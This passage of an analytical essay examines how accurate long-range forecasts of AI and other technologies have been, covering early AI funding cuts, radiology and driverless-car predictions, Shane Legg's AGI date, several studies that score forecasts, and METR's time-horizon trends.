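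Missed promises explain less of the funding cuts at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the main American funder of AI. Its support fell in the early 1970s, after the 1969 Mansfield Amendment required defence research to serve a military purpose. The amendment applied to every science the Pentagon funded, including fields whose researchers had made no such promises. Disappointment may have influenced which AI projects DARPA dropped first, but it does not explain why the agency turned away from basic research.

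Tight budgets may also have made the promises worse. Patrick Winston, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recalled in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers were "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration."

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, could not do certain things. Funding for such networks soon dwindled to almost nothing. That loss looks the most damaging today because larger neural networks now underlie nearly all advanced AI, but it had little to do with the dates in forecasts. Newspapers had printed extravagant claims for the networks in 1958, so disappointment may have contributed, but the textbook quoted by Muehlhauser attributes the decline to the book.

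Many histories call the years after 1973 the first "AI winter", but Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the decade from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He accepted that Lighthill and the Mansfield Amendment had hurt basic research, but found that the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's laboratory as a freshman in 1974, remembered it growing explosively.

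Much of the later money went to expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. By 1986 one of them was saving Digital Equipment an estimated $40 million a year by configuring customers' orders. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. Missed promises therefore seriously harmed machine translation and British AI, but they did not stop investors and governments from funding the field as a whole.

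### Researchers stop naming dates

The change in what researchers said lasted longer than the cuts. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Only three of the 65 forecasts he examined date from 1971 to 1992, and all three are extrapolations of computing power. He knew of no expert survey on the question between Michie's and one in 2005.

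Older researchers also warned younger ones against overclaiming. In 1984, during a boom, Drew McDermott chaired a panel that gave the field the phrase "AI winter", a warning about what might happen if expectations rose too high again. Embarrassment only partly explained the silence. Researchers had also found general intelligence very hard to build, while narrow programs worked and made money.

It is harder to establish whether the silence delayed preparation. In June 1972, before the silence had properly begun, Michie brought ten people, most of them AI researchers, to Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of intelligent machines. They listed the loss of control over systems too complex to understand, better tools for state surveillance and persuasion, and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". They then signed a conclusion that the technology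 needed more time to develop, without committing themselves to any action.

That spring, McCarthy had told Michie that human-level AI might take five hundred years or only five, and that policy could wait until researchers knew more. Powell thinks the group was disingenuous in claiming that it was too early. She attributes the claim to fear for their funding and to their faith that AI itself would help solve the problems. Michie tried in 1974, 1975 and 1976 to arrange another meeting but could not find enough money or participants.

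McCarthy was partly right, because neural networks later replaced the methods of 1972, and detailed safeguards designed for those methods would not have suited the later systems. Anyone who had prepared for AI by 1978, the date Good forecast, would have been decades early. But a wait that might last only five years was a poor reason to postpone thinking about policy, and the group named no event that would show when to start. Some of their ideas also made sense for almost any kind of AI, such as Michie's recommendation that November to audit computer programs.

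The inaction at Serbelloni had other causes, but the later silence made it easier to continue. Michie's survey had also asked about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible and most of the rest thought it substantial. This split was a good reason to ask again, but nobody seems to have done so for three decades. In 2011 the AI researcher Shane Legg said that serious study of the risks would remain on the fringe until people began to believe human-level AI could come within their lifetimes.

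### Radiologists and driverless cars

Forecasters began giving confident dates again with the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, told an audience in Toronto in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten.

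The ten years ran out in November 2026. American hospitals had ignored the advice. In 2025 they offered a then-record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology and were struggling to fill vacancies for qualified staff. Measured against his five-year forecast, the timing ratio for the end of demand for new radiologists was already above 1.7.

Hinton was closer to the truth about reading images. In the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers than with the standard method, in which two people read each scan, and had 44% less reading to do. But hospitals still needed radiologists, because their work also includes advising other doctors, carrying out procedures and taking legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Cheaper scans can also lead doctors to order more.

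In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong on timing but not on direction. That explanation is consistent with his forecast about performance but not with his advice to stop training radiologists, because a hospital that does so loses people for the whole job, not only for image analysis. Training takes about five years after medical school in the United States. If hospitals had followed his advice in 2017, they would have begun to run short of new radiologists in about 2022, so an error of a few years in timing would have done real harm.

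The deadlines for driverless cars were even more public. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to experience one within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have a fully autonomous car, with no steering wheel or pedals, carrying paying passengers in 2021. General Motors planned a service in large cities for 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

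Brin's forecast was the closest. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. This took eight years instead of the five he had forecast, a ratio of 1.6. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Tesla did not open its first small robotaxi service until June 2025, with an employee in each car. By then, the ratio for Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis had already reached about 3.6.

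The forecast "driverless cars by 2020" was right for one part of Arizona but almost nowhere else. It also gave investors little help in choosing a company. Ford closed its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024, a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Both companies were right about the direction of the technology, but they gave up while a competitor was already carrying passengers.

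### Shane Legg's forecast of 2028

Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, has predicted almost the same date for human-level AI since 1999. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reported his forecast as 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. The blogger thought such forecasts were likely to be wrong, arguing that human intelligence does not work by algorithms.

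Legg described his belief as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late years. The most likely year was 2025 and the mean was 2028, which puts the median at about 2027. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He said at the end of that year that his forecast was unchanged, but only the median had stayed about the same. The interval reported in 2009 left roughly 5% for the years after 2036, while his 2011 answers left 10% for the years after 2050.

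He also made forecasts that people could check sooner. Al Fin reported that he expected computers capable of 10¹⁸ calculations a second to be commonplace by 2020, but no supercomputer reached that speed on the standard test until 2022. At the end of 2011 he predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. The nearest match is probably Gato, a single network that DeepMind announced in May 2022. It could describe pictures, hold a conversation and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound. Even if it counts, the ratio is 1.3. Both forecasts were too early, but by much less than Good's or Minsky's.

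Legg now distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He would accept that someone had built it if a system passed a full set of such tasks and teams of people could not find a weak point after months of searching with complete access to its workings. Full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later.

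In the same interview he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. If it arrives at the end of 2027, his 1999 forecast will have a timing ratio of almost exactly 1. If "roughly human level" meant what he now calls full AGI, his schedule gives a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.2.

Either score would be remarkable for a forecast made nearly thirty years ahead, but it would be little evidence of how well AI researchers choose dates. Dozens of people have published forecasts of human-level AI since the 1990s, so one of them could be close to the right year by luck. Legg's date also has not yet passed, just as none of Good's had passed in 1970.

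## How often long-range technology forecasts get the date right

Herbert Simon's forecast for computer chess was off by a factor of four, while Shane Legg's date for human-level AI may prove almost exact. Neither famous cases like these nor a list of failures can show how far off the next forecast is likely to be. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works still rest on a few examples that suit the writer's view.

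Finding the typical error requires scoring a whole sample of forecasts. Researchers should choose the source, such as a book or a national survey, before they know how its forecasts turned out. They should also fix the scoring rules in advance and score every forecast that is clear enough to score, including the dull ones. For example, a sample that Muehlhauser commissioned includes a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached that level in about 2005, a timing ratio of 1.2. A list of famous forecasts would probably leave this one out, but planners need to know how common errors of that size are.

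### Two ways of counting a success

Two of the large studies compare the forecast date with the date of the event. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which began as a project for the US Defense Department, scored about 300 technology forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), the follow-up that Muehlhauser commissioned, scored 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects ranging from population to spacecraft. Both studies counted a forecast as successful if the event missed the forecast date, early or late, by no more than 30% of the forecast wait. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003, a timing ratio between 0.7 and 1.3.

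Other researchers checked only whether the forecast event had happened by a certain date. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) did this for 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute think tank listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored forecasts about weapons and other army equipment. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reported the results for Japan's national surveys of experts.

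| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Up to 10 | Within 30% of the forecast wait | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Same sample | 11 or more | Within 30% of the forecast wait | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on technology and other subjects | 10 or more | Within 30% of the forecast wait | 35% |
| Albright | 100 on technology | 33 | Judged to have happened by 2000 | About 45% |
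| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | 20–30 | Tested, on sale or in use by 2020 | Average score of 0.76 |
| Yokoo | Five surveys, 4,320 topics in all | Up to about 30 | Fully or partly realised by about 2009 | About 70% |

The results differ partly because the two rules measure different things. Suppose that in 1967 a forecaster expects an invention by 2000. If it arrives in 1975, the forecast passes a test of only whether the invention existed by 2000, although the timing ratio is 0.24 and anyone who relied on the date was unprepared. If it arrives in 2003, the forecast fails that test despite a ratio of 1.1. High scores in the last three rows are therefore evidence that forecasters chose the right technologies and did not expect them too soon, but not that their dates were accurate.

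### Forecasts scored against the actual date

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and how far ahead it looked had a significant effect on accuracy. Success fell steeply for forecasts more than ten years ahead. According to Kott and Perconti, the study excluded forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so the 14% applies to forecasts roughly 11 to 20 years ahead.

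Mullins, who had worked on the earlier study, found no such fall. Open Philanthropy chose 17 long-range reports, one of which the team dropped because it only cited other people's forecasts. According to Muehlhauser, the team also registered its plan publicly in advance. The success rate was about the same however far ahead the forecast looked:

| Forecast wait | Success rate | Success rate of a random guess |
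|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 33% | 13–22% |
| More than 20 years | 36% | 23–38% |

Mullins concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another, but the last column, from the same study, suggests that the shorter forecasts showed more skill. A margin of 30% gives a ten-year forecast a seven-year window and a thirty-year forecast a nineteen-year window, so the longer forecasts faced an easier test, yet they did no better. At ten years, the forecasters succeeded almost three times as often as a random guesser would have, while beyond twenty years they may have had little or no advantage.

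The figures for random guessing are doubtful, and Muehlhauser finds them unconvincing in both studies. Mullins assumed that each event was equally likely to fall in any of 59 years, the sum of the longest forecast wait in the sample and the largest error kept in it. A longer span would have made guessing look worse. It would be better to compare the forecasts with simple extensions of the latest trend, but nobody recorded what those would have been at the time.

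Mullins also reports that long-range forecasts are equally likely to be too early or too late. Among the events that happened, the average error was about six years, and the events came on average about one year before the forecast date. This is evidence against moving every forecast later by a fixed amount, but it covers only events that happened. Out of every 100 forecasts, roughly 35 succeeded, 22 named an event that happened at another time, and 43 named one that had not happened or for which the team had no date. If an event that had not happened eventually does, its forecast will have been too early. The full sample therefore probably leans towards dates that were too early, though nobody can yet calculate by how much.

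The sample has other weaknesses. The team could not establish the outcome of more than 300 of the 761 forecasts clear enough to score, and those may have done better or worse than the rest. The result also depends on the inclusion of two NASA reports, which supplied 65 forecasts, 34 of them successful. If all 65 count as technology forecasts, removing them lowers the success rate for technology from 37% to 21%, much closer to the 14% in the earlier study. NASA was also forecasting some of its own projects, such as the data rate of its relay satellites, and could help those forecasts come true.

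Among the methods with enough forecasts to compare, numerical trends had the highest success rate, at 48%, and expert opinion had the lowest, at 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, so we can't tell whether the method or that particular report was poor. The three reports that used numerical trends had success rates of 20%, 43% and 68%, a wider spread than the gap between the two methods.

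Some of the RAND forecasts also seemed to describe things that already existed. In one, RAND's experts predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The checkers matched this to the bazooka, which dates from 1942. The bazooka was already famous, so the experts probably meant something else.

### Forecasts scored only by a deadline

Albright asked eight experts to rate each of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations on a five-point scale, which Muehlhauser (2017) reproduces. The top two ratings meant that the innovation had materialised. The middle rating, "Not Yet", was for innovations that might still materialise, and the bottom two were for forecasts that were wrong. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least as good as the second-best.

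A rating of "Not Yet" nearly means right in direction and wrong in timing, but averaging the panel's ratings hides how many panelists chose it. A forecast counted as accurate if half the panel gave it the top rating and half chose "Not Yet".

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were accurate, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. The panel gave some of its best ratings to business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright's explanation is that computing and communications were already improving steadily and getting cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend; nothing comparable was happening in hibernation.

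Kahn and Wiener also stated their confidence, which few forecasters of their time did. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the claims that these innovations were very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser rejected a milder reading, that they thought each innovation merely had good odds, because the book also lists "less likely" innovations, to which they gave chances of up to 83%. They must have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that, so an accuracy of 45% shows extreme overconfidence.

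Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts for accuracy from 0 to 1, with four to ten of them judging each one. The average score was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour.

There are several reasons to doubt the high overall score:

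- Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' hedges, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available".
- The sample includes both a forecast that electromagnetic guns would be in use on aircraft and another author's forecast that they would not be available, so one of the two was almost bound to succeed.
- Both men held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory, which pays for long-range research, and they concluded that such forecasts are accurate enough to guide it.

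They also checked whether each forecast pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active, and 89% passed this looser test. Fusion power would have passed it in almost every decade since the 1950s, although there is still no commercial fusion plant.

Japan has the largest sample of long-range forecasts. Roughly every five years since 1971, its government has asked experts when they expect hundreds of possible advances to arrive, looking about thirty years ahead. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which the experts answer once, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Yokoo says the evaluators did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones, because it was often hard to say in which year something had been realised.

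The 70% also depends heavily on partial successes. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) found that, about twenty years after each survey, 28% of the topics in the first survey had been fully realised, but only 10% of those in the fifth. Later surveys included more basic science, so the fall may reflect harder topics rather than worse forecasters.

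*The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), contains the first official check of the Japanese surveys. It reports that 64% of the topics from 1971 had been realised at least in part, but the checkers scored only 530 of the 644 topics. They included those with forecast dates before 1991 and, apparently, added later ones only if they had already come true. That rule raises the success rate, because topics with later dates could count as successes but not as failures.

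The deadline test can miss large timing errors on individual topics. In 1992 the experts expected scientists to have the full sequence of human DNA in 2010. An international project announced it in 2003, which gives a ratio of 0.6. Just before Dolly the cloned sheep was announced in February 1997, they expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Yokoo blames that error on the use of a median, which hides the few experts who see a breakthrough coming. The dates for preventing cancer from spreading through the body were too early, and every new survey gave a later one. These examples are no more typical than the chess forecast, but a count of realised topics would treat the first two as successes.

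### Were Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein any good?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. To test this, he asked the firm Arb Research to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction rather than their forecasts. Arb collected about a third of the writers' nonfiction and scored the predictions in it. Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, mostly looking thirty years or more ahead, and Heinlein got about 35% right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) called the record mediocre but far from hopeless.

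The blogger Dan Luu was much harsher. He chose forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored Patrick Dixon at 10% accuracy and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%. He was also the critic who gave Ray Kurzweil 7%. Most of the others had made predictions too vague, too few or too distant to score. Luu thought these futurists applied one or two big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, to everything and knew little about each subject.

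Karnofsky and Luu chose different people, which explains much of the gap. Professional futurists attract attention with bold claims, while Asimov was often describing the future in passing. Each choice also has a bias. A reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that science fiction may become a classic partly because its future has not dated badly, so the three writers may have been better forecasters than most. Luu admits that he chose his examples of good forecasters from memory, after every futurist he had scored did poorly. This makes his comparison of good and bad techniques weak but does not affect the low scores.

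How a scorer reads a forecast matters almost as much. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this wrong, taking it to mean travel for ordinary people, because the passage is about an elderly aunt retiring to the Moon. A reader objected that Heinlein wrote this eight years before the first satellite. If any human spaceflight counts, Heinlein was right, since Yuri Gagarin flew in 1961, decades before the fifty years were up. If he meant mass travel, his timing ratio is already above 1.5.

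Arb's researchers also made a mistake in Heinlein's favour. They marked as correct his forecast that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft. When the same reader challenged the score, the person who collected the data agreed and changed it to "ambiguous". He also agreed that most of the predictions were far less precise than modern forecasters would accept.

Finally, Karnofsky and Luu set different standards. Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range forecasts are worth any attention, and he could conclude that they are if half of those on difficult questions were right. Arb graded the difficulty of each prediction, and Karnofsky thought many of Heinlein's correct predictions, such as the absence of time travel, were too obvious to count for much. Luu wanted to know whose methods to trust, which rules out a futurist who is wrong nine times out of ten. Both conclusions can be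 true, but neither is an estimate of how many years off a forecast is likely to be.

### Do AI forecasters always say twenty years?

Some critics suspect that people choose dates for AI without much regard to the evidence. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested two versions of this idea on 95 published forecasts of human-level AI. The first is that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away, soon enough to be exciting but too far off for them to be embarrassed if they are wrong. More than a third of the forecasts did put it 15 to 25 years away. The second is that people expect AI just before the end of their own lives, so that they can hope to see it. Armstrong and Sotala compared the forecast dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such pattern.

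The cluster of forecasts at 15 to 25 years ahead is suspicious, but it does not prove that the forecasters were careless. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always give a median date twenty years ahead, however many years have passed. But that person should explain why progress never raises the yearly chance.

The forecasts were also not all independent. According to Muehlhauser, most of those in a later version of the collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People in a close group read and persuade one another, so twenty similar dates from them may reflect only a few separate judgments. The cluster may show what these groups believed rather than how people in general forecast AI.

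Donald Michie's 1972 survey is a better guide to accuracy because it recorded researchers' views whether or not they wanted to publish a date. More than half of the answers turned out to be too early. But this is only one survey, and all the respondents answered the same question, so a single surprise in the field could make most of them wrong together.

### A base rate for long-range forecasts

The studies that measured timing put the chance of success for a technology forecast more than ten years ahead at between 14% and 37%. They counted a forecast as successful if the actual wait was within 30% of the forecast wait. A reasonable base rate to start from is about one in four.

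Suppose someone at the end of 2026 forecasts that a new technology will arrive at the end of 2046. A margin of 30% of the 20-year wait is six years, so the target period runs from the end of 2040 to the end of 2052. Without other information, the chance that the technology arrives in that period is about 25%. If the misses divide as they did in Mullins's sample, there is about a 25% chance that it arrives outside that period and a 50% chance that it still has not arrived when someone checks years later. The last figure is probably too high for a technology that is already close to working, because Mullins's sample included many forecasts about economies and populations.

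A forecast of AGI could deserve more or less than one in four. Albright, Kott and Perconti, and Yokoo all report better results for computing and information technology than for most other fields, which is a reason to go higher. But many of those successes came from extending a trend in cost or performance, and the scorers did not check the exact year. Forecasts of human-level AI have a worse record, so the figure might need to be lower.

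The base rate is most useful as a check on confidence. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that a technology will arrive between 2040 and 2052 is claiming to be about three times as reliable as the people in these samples, and should have a specific reason for that confidence.

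## Why the date is harder to forecast than the direction

Going by the base rate above, about three in four long-range technology forecasts miss their date by a wide margin. One reason is that forecasting a date takes more information than forecasting a direction. Many technologies arrive when a rising quantity, such as the computing power a dollar buys, passes the level the technology requires. A forecaster can get the direction right by knowing only that the quantity will keep rising until it reaches that level. Forecasting the date also requires knowing how high the level is and how fast the quantity will rise.

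### How far one wrong number moves the date

If the quantity doubles every D years and has to grow by a factor of F, then

wait = D × log₂(F)

where log₂(F) is the number of doublings in F. A quantity that doubles every two years and has to grow 32-fold needs five doublings, so the wait is ten years. If the job really requires k times as much as the forecaster assumed, the date moves later by D × log₂(k):

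| True requirement ÷ assumed requirement | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 years | 1.9 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 | 13.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 | 19.9 years | 5.8 years | 3.0 years |

Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, has a usual doubling time of two years. The other two doubling times come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people with the relevant expertise typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) estimated that this horizon doubled every 196 days, about seven months, from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities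 are improving rapidly* (November 2026).

A thousandfold mistake about what a job requires therefore shifts the forecast date by about 20 years at the pace of Moore's law, but only three at METR's latest pace. Two researchers who agree on the pace of progress can disagree enormously about how hard human-level AI is and still name dates a few years apart.

A mistake about the speed of progress causes a larger error in years on a longer forecast. Twenty doublings, which multiply a quantity by about a million, take six years at 3.6 months each and nearly twelve at seven months each. Forty doublings take twelve years at the faster rate and more than twenty-three at the slower one. The timing ratio is 1.9 in both cases. A wrong threshold adds the same number of years however long the forecast is, so its effect on the ratio shrinks as the forecast gets longer.

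### Arrhenius and the growth of coal burning

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the ground would warm or cool if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air changed. He mainly wanted to explain the ice ages, and he was right about the direction, since more carbon dioxide does make the planet warmer. *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* also gives the geologist Arvid Högbom's figures, which show that the world was producing about 500 million tons of coal a year and that burning it would release about a thousandth of the carbon dioxide already in the air.

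That passage gives no date for any warming. The forecast that people now quote against Arrhenius is his estimate that carbon dioxide would take 3,000 years to double if industry kept burning fuel at the 1896 rate. *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (Weart, 2018) reports this estimate. *Guernica* magazine puts his error at about 2,800 years, which makes the timing ratio about 0.07. Carbon dioxide has not yet doubled since 1896, so that ratio depends partly on a forecast of when it will.

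Steady growth in burning is enough to explain nearly all of the error. If the amount burned grows by a fraction g each year, the time needed to burn 3,000 years' worth at the original rate is

years = ln(1 + 3,000g) ÷ g

which gives about 205 years for growth of 2% a year and 150 years for 3%. Arrhenius did state his condition, and as a conditional forecast his figure has not failed. Anybody who dropped the condition and planned around 3,000 years was relying on a growth rate of zero. By 1908, when coal use had risen, Arrhenius was writing of a few centuries instead, according to Weart.

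### When the growth rate changes

The doubling time in METR's trend has also shortened. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The latest figure, 3.6 months, is about 110 days. Extending the long-run average at any of those points would have given dates that were too late.

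Switching to the newest rate is also risky. In January 2026, when the leading model's time horizon was measured at about five hours, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. In February, METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and in March, Cotra (2026) raised the forecast to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Counting from the release of the five-hour model in late November 2025, the revision cut the implied doubling time from nearly six months to about three. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours in METR's tests. METR had moved to a harder set of tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but the January forecast looks closer than the March one.

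The rate may keep changing. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months. If every later doubling takes just as long, twenty doublings take six years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take about 2.6 years, and if each takes 10% more, they take 17 years. With only a few months of data, a forecaster could hardly distinguish the last two cases.

The best evidence that progress is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's AI capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted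 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that AI was closer to fully automating AI research, and approaching it faster, than he had thought. In the formula, this means fewer doublings and a shorter doubling time D, and the effects of the two changes multiply. Fifteen doublings at 3.6 months each take 4.5 years, while twenty at seven months each take nearly twelve years.

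Progress may also slow, for two reasons. Davidson still thinks it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold research back later. Some of the recent speed also came from devoting a growing share of computing to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and that share cannot keep growing for ever.

### When the measure is not the goal

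Using METR's trend to forecast when AGI will arrive assumes that ever longer time horizons on software tasks will lead to AGI. There are reasons to doubt this.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. When the trend rises quickly, part of the reason may be that longer tasks in that range are not much harder for AI.

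The human times are uncertain too, because METR often had only a few successful attempts to average and sometimes had to estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for this uncertainty. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. Neither error changes a forecast date much. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about four months, and a 10% change in the doubling time shifts a six-year forecast by about seven months.

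A larger doubt is whether progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to other work. The research organisation Epoch AI found progress accelerating on three measures, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can automatically check answers and reward a model for correct ones. METR has begun to test judgment as well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

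*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared AI performance on benchmarks with performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google, drawing partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The benchmark estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time was 33 times the figure for OpenAI's own work and 41 times the figure for work at Google.

How far the gap between benchmark tasks and real work delays the forecast date depends on whether the gap is stable. If the time horizon on real work is 33 times shorter but grows just as fast, it is five doublings behind, which is 18 months at METR's latest pace. If it also grows more slowly, the forecaster has the wrong rate, and the delay grows with every doubling still to come. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. Four months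 is too short to tell whether the slower growth will last, which matters much more for the date than the factor of 33.

### Random variation

Even a forecaster with the right threshold and a sound method will miss, because progress is uneven. Farmer and Lafond measured the size of such forecast errors in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. For each past date, they calculated the average rate of change over the previous five years, extended it by up to 20 years, and compared the forecast with actual costs.

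They measured each error against the technology's usual year-to-year variation. The square of that error grew roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to work out the rate. The first term comes from good and bad years, whose effects accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the average rate, an error that the forecaster repeats every year.

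When the rate is estimated from five yearly changes, the sum is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead, so the typical error (its square root) is about nine times as large. Misjudging the rate accounts for four-fifths of the squared error at 20 years. The two terms are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back, and for longer forecasts the error from misjudging the rate is larger. METR's record starts in 2019, so if AI progress behaves like these costs, a wrong rate is the main source of error for any date after about 2033.

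Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panel prices shows how much safer it is to forecast the direction than the date. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year for decades, so they gave only a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. But the typical yearly variation was about 15%, or a year and a half of average progress. By their formula, even with 33 years of data, the typical error in the forecast for 2030 equals about ten years of average progress.

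Faster progress reduces this kind of error only slightly, because across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also varied more. On the line fitted to them, a typical year's variation equals about twelve months of progress for a technology improving by 10% a year, and about ten months for one improving by 50%. When a technology doubles quickly, misjudging the threshold changes the forecast date only a little, as in the table above, but a run of bad years can delay its arrival almost as much as it would for a slower technology.

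The sample also makes direction look easier to forecast than it is, because Farmer and Lafond left out the 13 technologies whose costs were not clearly falling. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

### Causes that a growth curve leaves out

**Several parts have to be ready.** The video telephone needed cheap cameras, fast connections and enough other people to call. If a product needs four parts, and each has an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2035, the chance that all four are ready is about 6%. For the product to have a 50% chance, each part would need an 84% chance. Forecasters who watch the most advanced part therefore predict dates that are too early. The effect is weaker when one advance, such as cheaper chips, helps every part.

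**Adoption takes longer than invention.** Buyers have to replace equipment that still works, retrain staff and sometimes wait for a change in the law. This delay also leads forecasters to pick dates that are too early, but only when they are predicting use rather than invention. Faster research does little to shorten it.

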